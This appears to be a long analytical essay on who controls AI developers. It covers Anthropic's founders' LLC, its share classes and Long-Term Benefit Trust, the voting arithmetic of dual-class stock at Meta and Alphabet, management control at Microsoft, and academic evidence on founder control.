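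### How seven people vote one share

The initial members of the founders' company, Founder LLC, are Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. A majority of the members decides how to cast the company's votes, so four founders, with less than 6 per cent of the equity between them, can decide a general vote even if the other three and every outside shareholder oppose them.

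If the members cannot form a majority, the LLC's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A vote. Suppose three founders favour a merger, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A shareholders back it by 60 to 40. The LLC's 50.1 per cent then also splits 60 to 40, and the merger passes with 60 per cent overall. Outside investors can therefore affect the outcome only when the founders are split, and even then the founders' own Class A shares count in the Class A vote.

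Founders can also lose their places in the LLC. The grounds include resigning from Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares and removal for "cause", according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). If that list is complete, a board that lost confidence in Amodei could dismiss him without cause, but he would keep his share of the founders' vote. The limit on selling is loose enough that, by Lichtenberg's calculation, a founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and keep a say.

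The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. When exactly three remain, two of them make a majority. If both had given away 98 per cent of their stock, they would own about 10 million shares, or 0.06 per cent of the company, and would still direct 50.1 per cent of the general vote. That gap between investment and votes would be wider than the one at Cities Service, one of the worst cases Means found.

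The founders' share may not end when the original seven founders are gone. In the Reuters report, which drew on an earlier copy of the prospectus, co-founders "or their successors" counted towards the minimum. If founders can name their successors, the share could last much longer than a working life.

After Class F, Anthropic also plans to divide its board into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Companies once used such staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since dropped them. On a board of seven, only two or three seats would come up for election each year. The trust would still fill most of the seats. Public shareholders would elect the remaining directors and would need more than one election to replace them all.

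### The trust since 2023

Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company explained that it wanted directors to have the accountability and incentives to balance profit against the public benefit when its decisions would have effects far beyond its own business. The trust was to have five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company.

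The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Unlike the executives Means described, they supervise the company but do not manage it.

Turnover among the trustees has been high for a body meant to focus on the long term. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had become a trustee. He left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, joined in the summer, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October. They serve with Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, and Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. One of the five seats was empty when Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October.

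Cuéllar's move raises a question about the trust's independence. A trustee who might want a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even if the trust's rules forbid him to own its stock. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar did anything improper as a trustee.

The trust's power over the board grew in stages. It was due to gain the power to elect a majority by 2027, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. Its appointees became a majority on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. That date comes from Parallax's *The Trust*, an anonymous blog post with a muddled list of directors, but other evidence supports the date. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, counted four trust seats out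 of seven. That spring, they were presumably held by Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell and Jay Kreps, a software executive.

The trust's majority lasted only weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, although it had the right to choose a majority of the board. That left six directors, three of them chosen by the trust. If those three disagreed with the other three, the charter then in force let Amodei, the chief executive, break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

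### What the trust can and cannot do

With all four of the trust's board seats filled, its directors could dismiss Amodei as chief executive by four votes to three. The trust could also replace any of the four who refused to act. It could not remove Amodei from the board, because Class F and Class A shareholders elect him, his sister and a third director, and the founders' share decides those elections.

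The trustees cannot stop a model's release themselves, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt one without dismissing anyone. Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or setting strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can only choose directors and offer advice that executives may ignore. To block a launch against the chief executive's wishes, they would have to persuade their directors to overrule him or find new directors who would, which would take too long to stop a launch planned for the following week.

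According to loops, the September 2026 charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. This notice gives the trustees a chance to act, but not the knowledge to judge a safety test. The four current trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thought the trust looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

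In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust appointed both, and neither made his career in AI. They can presumably ask more detailed questions than the trustees, and they vote on the board, so the trust's influence over a particular model probably depends more on them than on anyone else.

### An executive on the nominating committee

The prospectus describes Anthropic as a "controlled company", Nasdaq's term for a listed company in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. According to KSL, Anthropic has this status because of the trust's control over the board. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from some of its usual rules, including the requirement that independent directors handle board nominations.

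Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee. She is the company's president, its board chair and the chief executive's sister. The trust keeps its right to elect its own directors, but an executive now helps find and present candidates, a practice that Fama and Jensen defended and Means distrusted.

The exemption exists because Nasdaq assumes that a controlling holder can protect its own interests without independent directors. At Anthropic, the controlling holder was created to supervise management, yet management benefits from the exemption. The company did not have to use it. Hastings, as lead independent director, provides a partial check on management.

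### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's power over the board depends on the rules for amending the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a lawyers' account published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described three ways to amend the original arrangement. The trustees and shareholders could agree to a change, as could the trustees and directors until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of shareholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' consent.

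The lawyers called this last route, the override provision, "a kind of failsafe" for shareholders. They said the required supermajority would rise over time, as people learned how the trust worked and as more powerful technology made a firm commitment more important. They also described the trust as a modest experiment. A company trying a new form of governance has good reason to leave itself a way out in case the trustees turn out to be incompetent.

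Critics objected that Anthropic had not published the share of votes needed to end the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that outsiders could not tell whether the trust had any real power without seeing the trust agreement. If holders of two-thirds of the votes can end the trust, a founder group with 20 per cent cannot protect it from the other investors. If the threshold is 90 per cent, any holder with a little over 10 per cent can protect it. The post added that even people who weren't trying to sabotage the trust could easily write an agreement that left it weak in practice.

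The charter did not settle the matter. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier reading of the document, concluded to its author's surprise that the Class T stock would exist forever unless the trust chose to convert it. The version that loops read in October 2026 also required the trust's consent, along with supermajorities of several classes of stock. Both readings are compatible with the lawyers' account, because shareholders would not need to cancel the Class T share if they could rewrite the agreement governing how its holder uses it. From this, loops inferred that the override had to be in the trust agreement.

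Anthropic finally published that agreement on 26 October 2026, as Exhibit 99.1 to its prospectus, with the founders' agreement as Exhibit 99.2. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' votes come from Class E stock. A month earlier, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described this stock as a tie-breaking vote on some corporate questions. According to Rijo, Class E pays nothing, co-founders cannot hold it, and an employee who goes to work for a rival loses it.

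On this reading, the founders and the employees can end the trust's power only if both groups agree. The strength of the trust then depends on how large a majority of Class E holders the charter and the trust agreement require. A bare majority of staff would be much easier to win than three-quarters, though the difference may be smaller than it looks, since nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed their chief executive in 2023.

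Outside investors now have less control. Class A stock can never carry more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so its holders cannot form a majority on a general question, let alone a supermajority, unless the founders join them or disagree among themselves. Before the listing, Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could end the trust, as Fortune reported in June, but that argument no longer clearly applies.

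Whether the trust is safer now depends on whether investors or the founders are the greater threat to it. The founders' share makes it much harder for investors to remove trustees who stand in the way of profit. But the trust also exists to appoint directors who can supervise the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and he and his co-founders now hold half of the power to overrule it. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei and the other founders took his side, the employees would decide whether the trust kept its powers.

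Ordinary members of the public cannot enforce the trust agreement. According to the 2023 lawyers' account quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that right belonged to the company and to shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. OpenAI's critics can at least write to two attorneys general who have agreements with the foundation.

Anthropic has also provided for the trust losing its Class T share. According to the company's filing, directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. But the MPower ruling showed that such provisions leave informed and disinterested directors wide discretion, and the new holder of the share would choose the directors who exercise it.

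### Two decisions in February 2026

Anthropic's leaders made two decisions within a few days that tested the company's commitments. They relaxed a promise and kept to a limit despite some drawbacks.

The first concerned the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for matching safety measures to the abilities of its models. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with a model's abilities, whatever competitors did. On 24 February 2026 it dropped that unilateral commitment. There was a serious argument for doing so, since a pause by one developer may achieve little if its rivals carry on. Parallax also argues that a fixed ceiling had given the company a reason to misreport how close it was to reaching it.

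Under the 2024 version of the policy, the chief executive and another senior officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure, the board had to consult the trustees but made the final decision, and they could not veto it. The trustees' appointees did not yet hold a majority of board seats. The trustees do not appear to have objected in public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they supported the change, argued against it in private or had little to say.

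The trustees' later conduct is slightly more informative. From April the trust could elect most of the directors, so determined trustees could have looked for people who would restore the commitment. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would still slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. The trustees either agree with this position or do not think it is worth opposing.

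The second decision concerned the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Amodei rejected the Pentagon's demand in a public statement on 26 February. The next day the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic went to court.

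Amodei announced that refusal himself, and the public argument was between him and the government. One trustee, Fontaine, knew the defence establishment well, but no trustee or outside director is publicly known to have shaped the decision. They may have advised Amodei privately. The episode shows that Anthropic's leadership was willing to give up revenue for a principle. It is weak evidence about the trust, because Amodei was already refusing and nobody needed to overrule him.

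The February dispute also complicates the case for Class F, because the founders defied the Pentagon without having extra votes. Private investors who had chosen the company partly for its mission may have been more patient than public shareholders will be, so the founders could reasonably want more protection after a listing. But this is a prediction about future shareholders, and the dispute does not test it.

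The creation of the founders' share may be the better test of the trust, because the board had to propose it before shareholders could vote. When Anthropic sought their approval in September, the trust had apparently appointed three of the six directors, and Amodei had an obvious personal interest in the outcome, which should have prevented him from breaking a tie. The three appointees could probably have blocked the plan by voting together. They evidently did not, although the plan gave the people they supervise a lasting majority of the general vote and a part in overruling the trust. They may have thought the new override was better than the old one, which investors controlled. Outsiders would learn more about the trust's independence from an account of the appointees' reasons than from another distinguished appointment.

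### The case for insulation

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that the structure may lead to decisions against shareholders' financial interests, even in the long term. It gives examples of revenue it has already given up. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and it chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. Shareholders with a vote might have pressed for wider access to the model and for the generators.

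The argument fits the theory of amoral drift. Hart and Zingales proposed shares with extra votes as one remedy for this drift. Anthropic's version also gives one person less control than most do. Amodei needs the support of three other founders to direct the founders' vote, and the seven have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020. They have also pledged to give away most of the wealth that might otherwise tempt them to put profit first.

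Founder control has not generally been bad for investors, at least in the first few years. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public in the United States since 1980. Over their first three years, those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. This is weak evidence that founder control caused the better returns, because founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes when investors are eager to buy, and these companies might have done well anyway. Three years is also a short period for judging a share that may last for decades.

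### The case against it

Some critics object on behalf of shareholders. Reuters pointed to Meta, whose founder also controls the vote. Shareholder activists had pressed Meta for years over children's safety, the company resisted them, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle related claims. Besides demanding faster profits, investors sometimes notice a danger that the leadership has an interest in ignoring. Anthropic's public shareholders can now raise such a danger at an annual meeting, but they cannot win the vote.

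Popular AI objects more broadly that a small group will shape Claude's safety rules, access and acceptable uses for years, no matter who buys the stock or pays for the product. Anthropic answers that the trust is outside that group. This answer would be stronger if the founders had no part in overruling the trust, or if the trust had kept all its board seats filled in 2026.

Mowshowitz doubts that the founders will use their freedom for safety. He thought the prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to avoid them, and he read its central business plan as using AI to build better AI so as not to lose to rivals. A prospectus is a sales document that lawyers write with lawsuits in mind, so its tone is imperfect evidence of what the founders would do in a crisis. But his point about rivals would hold even if the founders were entirely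 sincere, because the founders' share protects them from shareholders but not from competitors. Anthropic gave competitors as its reason for not pausing alone.

The two sides are partly arguing about different risks. One is that public investors will undermine careful development, and Anthropic's structure is probably the strongest protection against this that any listed AI developer has. The other is that the seven founders, capable people who have worked together for years, will all make the same mistake. The protection against that consists of four directors, the trustees who appoint them and the votes of the founders' own employees. So far, none of these three groups is publicly known to have overruled the founders.

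## Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft: AI laboratories inside listed companies

Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each run an AI laboratory inside a much larger listed business. None has a trust or foundation that appoints the board, so whoever wins the ordinary shareholder votes controls the laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes and is its chief executive. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, but a hired executive, Sundar Pichai, runs the company. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its chief executive, Satya Nadella, depends on a board that thousands of scattered shareholders elect. Of the three, Microsoft is closest to what Berle and Means called management control.

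| | Meta | Alphabet | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Mark Zuckerberg, a founder | Sundar Pichai, hired | Satya Nadella, hired |
| Controlling block of votes | Zuckerberg, 60.8% | Page and Brin, 52.7% together | None |
| That block's share of the equity | 13.5% | Between 6% and 11% | None |
| Who can elect the whole board | Zuckerberg alone | Page and Brin, if they agree | A majority of the votes cast |
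| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace its members | The board, or Page and Brin by replacing it | The board |

*Control of three listed AI developers in 2026. The figures for Meta and Alphabet are from April.*

### The arithmetic of ten-vote shares

Meta and Alphabet both have Class A shares, which trade publicly and carry one vote each, and unlisted Class B shares with ten votes each. Suppose a founder owns a fraction x of a company's shares, all with ten votes, and the public owns the rest with one vote each. The founder then has 10x votes for every 1 − x votes the public has, so the founder's share of the votes, v, is

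v = 10x / (10x + 1 − x) = 10x / (1 + 9x).

The founder has a majority of the votes if v is more than one half. This requires 20x > 1 + 9x, or x > 1/11, which is just over 9.09 per cent of the equity. With k votes per founder share, the threshold is 1/(k + 1), so twenty-vote shares would lower it to about 4.8 per cent. A founder with 13.6 per cent of the equity in ten-vote shares has 1.36/2.224 of the votes, or about 61 per cent.

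Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sent shareholders before their annual meeting, lists 2,196 million Class A and 342.4 million Class B shares on 1 April. Zuckerberg held 341.8 million of the Class B shares, or 13.5 per cent of all Meta shares. The formula gives him 60.9 per cent of the votes, close to the 60.8 per cent Meta reports. The figures differ slightly because other people own the remaining half-million or so Class B shares. His wedge is about 47 percentage points.

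Class B shares generally become Class A shares when their holder sells them. Zuckerberg could still sell about 110 million shares, nearly a third of his holding, and keep a majority of the votes. He can also borrow against his shares instead of selling them, and one of his holding companies has pledged 12 million as collateral for debt.

Non-voting shares lower the threshold further. If a fraction n of the company's shares carries no votes, a founder with ten-vote shares needs only (1 − n)/11 of the equity. Alphabet's Class C shares carry no votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis of the company's filings, puts them at 45 per cent of all shares, which lowers the threshold from 9.1 to 5.0 per cent.

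Page has 27.4 per cent of Alphabet's votes and Brin 25.3 per cent, through ten-vote shares that amount to about 6 per cent of the company. They also own non-voting stock, which brings their total stake to less than 11 per cent, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Alphabet pays its staff in non-voting Class C shares, so it can issue new stock to them every year without reducing the founders' share of the votes.

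### How Meta's outside shareholders vote

In 2026 the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management again asked Meta to move to one vote per share, according to Boardroom Alpha, a provider of company data. The proposal gave the board seven years, or another period it could justify, to phase out the extra votes. Meta's directors opposed it, arguing that the existing structure lets them and management focus on the long term.

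The proposal failed on 27 May, with 1.31 billion votes for and 3.65 billion against, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Class B shares carried 3.42 billion of the votes at the meeting. If these were all cast against the proposal, as the board recommended, about 85 per cent of the remaining votes supported it. This is an estimate because Meta does not publish results by share class, but the assumption is fairly safe, since Zuckerberg owns nearly all the Class B stock.

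Another proposal asked Meta to publish how shareholders other than Zuckerberg had voted. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors with many religious members, argued that this would show how much support each proposal had without changing anybody's rights. By the same method, roughly 65 per cent of the outside votes were in favour, but Zuckerberg's votes were enough to defeat the proposal.

Outside shareholders also lost a vote on a director, John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor. They withheld about 56 per cent of their votes from him, but he kept his seat. They withheld only about 21 per cent from Zuckerberg. Most of them apparently want him to run Meta but do not want his position to be guaranteed.

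Meta's shareholder proposals on AI and child safety would have failed even without Zuckerberg's extra votes. A proposal for a report on how Meta oversees the data it uses for AI won about a third of the outside votes, and one on chatbots and data protection won about a fifth. A proposal to tie executives' pay to child safety got about 11 per cent, three months before Meta's settlement over children's safety. Some shareholders had warned of that danger, but most outside investors voted against this remedy.

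### Spending and reorganising

Zuckerberg has used his freedom most visibly in AI. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta split the division into four groups in August and cut about 600 of its jobs in October. Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's older AI research laboratory, announced in November that he was leaving. According to Meta's proxy statement, Dina Powell McCormick now helps lead Meta Compute, which builds the company's computing capacity. She left the board in December after less than a year as a director.

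Meta's capital spending, mostly on data centres and their equipment, reached about $72 billion in 2025. That October, its shares fell 11 per cent in a day after it warned that spending would grow much faster. Three months later it forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, and shareholders did not vote on the spending for either year.

Shareholders at Alphabet and Microsoft, like those at Meta, do not vote on capital spending. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion in 2025, or 23 per cent of its revenue, against 36 per cent at Meta. Microsoft spent about $88 billion in the year to June 2025, including leases, or 31 per cent of revenue. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, yet its share fell between those of the two founder-controlled companies, so Meta's high spending is poor evidence that Zuckerberg's votes caused it. Founder control does affect what investors could do if the spending went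 badly.

Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds in 2022. In October of that year Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter owned Meta shares, published a letter asking Zuckerberg to cut staff costs by a fifth and spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse, his plan for virtual worlds. The next month Meta announced 11,000 redundancies, and more followed in 2023. But Reality Labs, the division responsible for the metaverse, lost $16 billion in 2023, more than three times the limit Gerstner had proposed. It still accounted for 18 per cent of Meta's costs in 2025, or about $21 billion.

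Zuckerberg accepted the part of Gerstner's advice that fit his own plans. He had good reason to listen, because he owned more of the company than anyone else and Meta pays employees largely in stock. A falling share price can influence a controlling founder, but it cannot force him to give up a project he believes in.

### What shareholders won in court

Minority shareholders can sue when they cannot win a vote, and at Meta they have done so twice with some effect.

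The first dispute was about control. In 2016 Facebook, as Meta was then called, planned to give every shareholder two new non-voting shares for each share they held. Zuckerberg could then have sold the new shares to fund his philanthropy without losing votes. In the formula above, n would have been two-thirds, and the stake he needed for a majority would have dropped from 9.1 to about 3 per cent. Investors sued, arguing that the directors who negotiated the plan had failed to protect them. Text messages in evidence showed that one of those directors, Marc Andreessen, had advised Zuckerberg during the negotiations. Facebook abandoned the plan in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

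The second suit concerned privacy. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission a $5 billion penalty for breaking an earlier promise about users' data. The penalty followed the discovery that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of users. Shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and executives on the company's behalf, seeking more than $8 billion. They alleged that the defendants had knowingly let the violations continue.

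The trial opened in Delaware's Court of Chancery on 16 July 2025. The parties settled the next day, when Andreessen was due to give evidence, and Zuckerberg never testified. The parties later disclosed that Meta would receive $190 million, about 2 per cent of what the shareholders had sought. Because of the settlement, the court did not decide whether the directors had done anything wrong. Andreessen is still on the board, which counts him as independent.

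The earlier suit was therefore the more effective check, because it stopped a change in control before it happened. The privacy suit came years after the conduct and did not reduce Zuckerberg's power. Both kinds of suit will also be harder for future plaintiffs. In March 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed shareholders' access to the company records they use to prepare such cases, and gave controlling shareholders new protection when they make deals with their own companies.

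### Alphabet's founders and their hired executive

Page and Brin gave up their executive jobs at Alphabet in December 2019, when Pichai, already head of Google, also took over the parent company. They remain directors. Page chairs the board's executive committee, and Brin and Pichai are its other members. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* notes that the committee did not meet in 2025, so any direction they give Pichai evidently reaches him in other ways. Brin has been the more visible of the two. He returned to work with the teams building Google's Gemini models after ChatGPT appeared, and in February 2025 *The New York Times* reported a memo in which he recommended that they work 60 hours a week.

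Neither founder alone has a majority of the votes. If they disagreed about replacing Pichai, the holders of the other 47 per cent would decide. This gives outside shareholders more potential influence than they have at Meta, though no such disagreement has become public.

Alphabet's shareholders dislike unequal voting rights even more than Meta's do. A proposal for equal voting received 31.1 per cent of the vote in June 2026, or an estimated 95.9 per cent without the Class B votes. Only an estimated 40.7 per cent of outside votes supported executives' pay, and Alphabet will not hold another vote on pay until 2029. The results on AI proposals resembled Meta's. The most popular, for a report on the data used to train models, would have received about 38 per cent without the founders and their allies.

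Pichai, a hired executive, has less security than Zuckerberg because Alphabet's founders, Page and Brin, can remove him. Page and Brin do not supply most of the company's capital, but Pichai needs their confidence first. Other shareholders' opinions matter mainly if they persuade one of the two.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Alphabet's main AI laboratory once sought independence from this chain of command. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Google agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the technology but never published its membership. According to *Time*, the founders also obtained a promise that nobody would use their AI for military or surveillance purposes.

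DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more autonomy. Olson (2021) reported in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* that they wanted a legal structure like those of nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over and DeepMind would not get that structure. Instead, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

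DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with when they tried to negotiate limits on Google, because they had already sold it the company. Google owned all of DeepMind and paid for its research. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion that the laboratory owed. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the models, the computers and the company's name. OpenAI's nonprofit board, by contrast, had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, although it could not make the decision last.

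Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, in April 2023. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, and reports to Pichai. He probably has more real authority than before, because his laboratory now builds the models that Google's products depend on and few of his superiors can judge its research as well as he can. His formal authority is delegated by Pichai, whose own authority comes from a board that Page and Brin can elect.

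The promise about military use did not last either. In February 2025 Google revised its published principles and dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. Hassabis and another executive signed the post announcing the new version. The post argued that democracies should lead in AI, and Hassabis may sincerely have changed his mind. But if he had objected, he would have had no independent board to appeal to.

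### Microsoft: no controlling shareholder

Suleyman now runs Microsoft's own AI laboratory, Microsoft AI. Nadella hired him in March 2024 to lead the new division, which announced a superintelligence team the following year. His superiors owe their positions to a very different group of shareholders.

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report, lists 7.43 billion common shares, each with one vote. The largest holders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, which invest other people's money and each own less than a tenth of the company. Vanguard reorganised in January 2026, and parts of it now report their holdings separately, so even these blocks may be splitting up. Nadella owns about 0.01 per cent of Microsoft.

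By Means's test, Microsoft is clearly under management control. The board nominates its own candidates, and on 8 December 2026 shareholders will choose eleven directors from eleven nominees. 凤凰网's *微软董事Walmsley放弃2026年连任竞选，董事会规模将缩减至11人* (2026) reports that ten of the eleven are independent and that they have served for an average of 6.8 years. Alphabet's directors average 17 years, but Meta's average 6.5, so short tenure does not show that a board is independent of the chief executive. Bishop's *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (2026) reports that one of the new nominees is John Collison, president of the payments company Stripe. His brother Patrick, Stripe's chief executive, is a director of Meta.

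Satya Nadella has been Microsoft's chief executive since February 2014 and its chairman since June 2021. The New York State Common Retirement Fund, a pension fund for public employees, has asked shareholders to vote on 8 December to split the two jobs (Reed, 2026, *Satya Nadella Holds Microsoft Ceo Role With Chairman Since June 2021*). It argues that combining them weakens the board's oversight. The board replies that Nadella's knowledge of the business makes him the best person to lead it. Sandra Peterson, the lead independent director, runs his yearly performance review and coordinates the board's oversight of succession.

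The fund has the better argument on principle. Fama and Jensen wanted one group to propose decisions and another to approve them, and a chairman usually influences what the board discusses and when. Microsoft also had a separate chairman, John Thompson, for Nadella's first seven years, so the company can work with one. But the change would matter less than it seems if Peterson already does most of what an independent chair would do.

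Microsoft's shareholders have more power than those of the Pennsylvania Railroad, Means's example from 1929. A nominee for Microsoft's board needs a majority of the votes cast (Microsoft, 2025). Holders of 85 per cent of the shares voted at the 2025 meeting, so owners of about 43 per cent of the company could defeat a nominee. Three or four fund managers could supply much of those votes, though they rarely oppose a profitable company's board.

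Investors helped to change Microsoft's leadership in 2013. ValueAct, an investment firm with less than 1 per cent of the stock, pressed for changes in strategy and won the support of larger shareholders. In August the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, who owned about 4 per cent and had been under pressure from the board to move faster, announced that he would retire. A week later Microsoft agreed to offer ValueAct's president a seat on the board. The search for Ballmer's successor led to Nadella's appointment. Gerstner also had sound arguments at Meta in 2022, but he could not have won a vote there even with the support of larger shareholders.

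A vote at Microsoft is therefore more informative than the same vote at Meta. In December 2025 just over 26 per cent of Microsoft's votes went to a proposal for a report on whether customers, such as armed forces, misuse its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. The figure comes from *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing by Investor Advocates for Social Justice in support of the proposal. The proposal comes up again on 8 December. Meta's proposal for equal voting also got 26 per cent, but that included about 85 per cent of outside shareholders' votes. Microsoft's directors have to worry that a proposal with 26 per cent support will later win a majority.

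The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has moved to end federal oversight of shareholder proposals, which could let companies exclude them more easily. Microsoft agreed to keep accepting proposals through 2027, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026).

Boards without a controlling shareholder can also use pay to influence an executive. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nadella's pay fell to $90.6 million in the latest financial year, partly because of weak revenue from the Xbox games business. Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 and no new stock awards, which removes one source of self-dealing but also means his board cannot use pay to influence him.

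### Evidence on dual-class companies

Dual-class companies made up about 10 per cent of American stock-market listings over four and a half decades, but 41 per cent in 2025, according to figures from Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Of the 31 technology companies that listed that year, 15 had more than one class of stock.

In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) compiled a nearly complete list of American dual-class companies from the mid-1990s to 2002. These made up about 6 per cent of listed companies. On average, insiders had roughly 60 per cent of the votes and 40 per cent of the equity. Companies had a higher market value relative to their assets when insiders owned more of the equity, and a lower one when insiders had more of the votes.

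A low value may be a cause of the share structure rather than an effect, because founders do not choose share structures at random. The economists looked for features that make a dual-class structure more likely but should not otherwise affect a company's value, such as a person's name in the company's name. The resulting estimates pointed the same way but were less certain.

*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) examined where the lost value might go by comparing dual-class companies with wider and narrower gaps between insiders' votes and their equity. Where the gap was wider, chief executives earned more and companies made more acquisitions that reduced shareholders' wealth. Investors also placed less value on each extra dollar that these companies held in cash or spent on equipment and buildings, presumably because they expected insiders to use it badly.

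These findings bear directly on an AI developer that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centres, but they come from quite different companies. The typical insiders in *Extreme Governance* had a wedge of 20 points, compared with Zuckerberg's 47, and many of the companies were newspapers, broadcasters and family businesses. Meta was worth about $1.5 trillion in 2026, although those findings suggest it should be in more trouble than most companies.

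Time since listing may explain part of the conflict between these studies and Ritter's finding that dual-class technology companies do well in their first three years. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2018) matched dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. The dual-class companies started with higher valuations, but the advantage disappeared six to nine years after listing. Google, which listed in 2004, and Meta, which listed in 2012, have both passed that point. Investors seem to value a founder's control most when the founder's plan is new.

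### Small stakes and founders' vision

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue that this control becomes more dangerous as a founder's stake shrinks. If a decision gives the controller a private benefit B but costs the company L, a controller with a fraction α of the equity bears only αL of the cost, so he gains whenever L is less than B/α. With half the equity, he gains as long as the company loses less than $2 for each dollar of his private benefit. With Zuckerberg's 13.5 per cent the limit is $7.40, and with 5 per cent it is $20.

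The danger therefore grows faster as the stake gets smaller. Cutting the stake from 50 to 25 per cent raises the figure by $2, while cutting it from 10 to 5 per cent raises it by $10. In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), Bebchuk and Kastiel found that most of the dual-class controllers they examined could let their stakes fall below 10 per cent without losing control. A hired executive such as Nadella has a far smaller stake, but the board can dismiss him.

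*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) argues against control that never ends. Its example is Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media companies Viacom and CBS in his nineties, while litigants disputed his mental capacity in court. A founder who was the best person to lead a company when it listed may no longer be the best twenty years later. The paper proposes that extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them.

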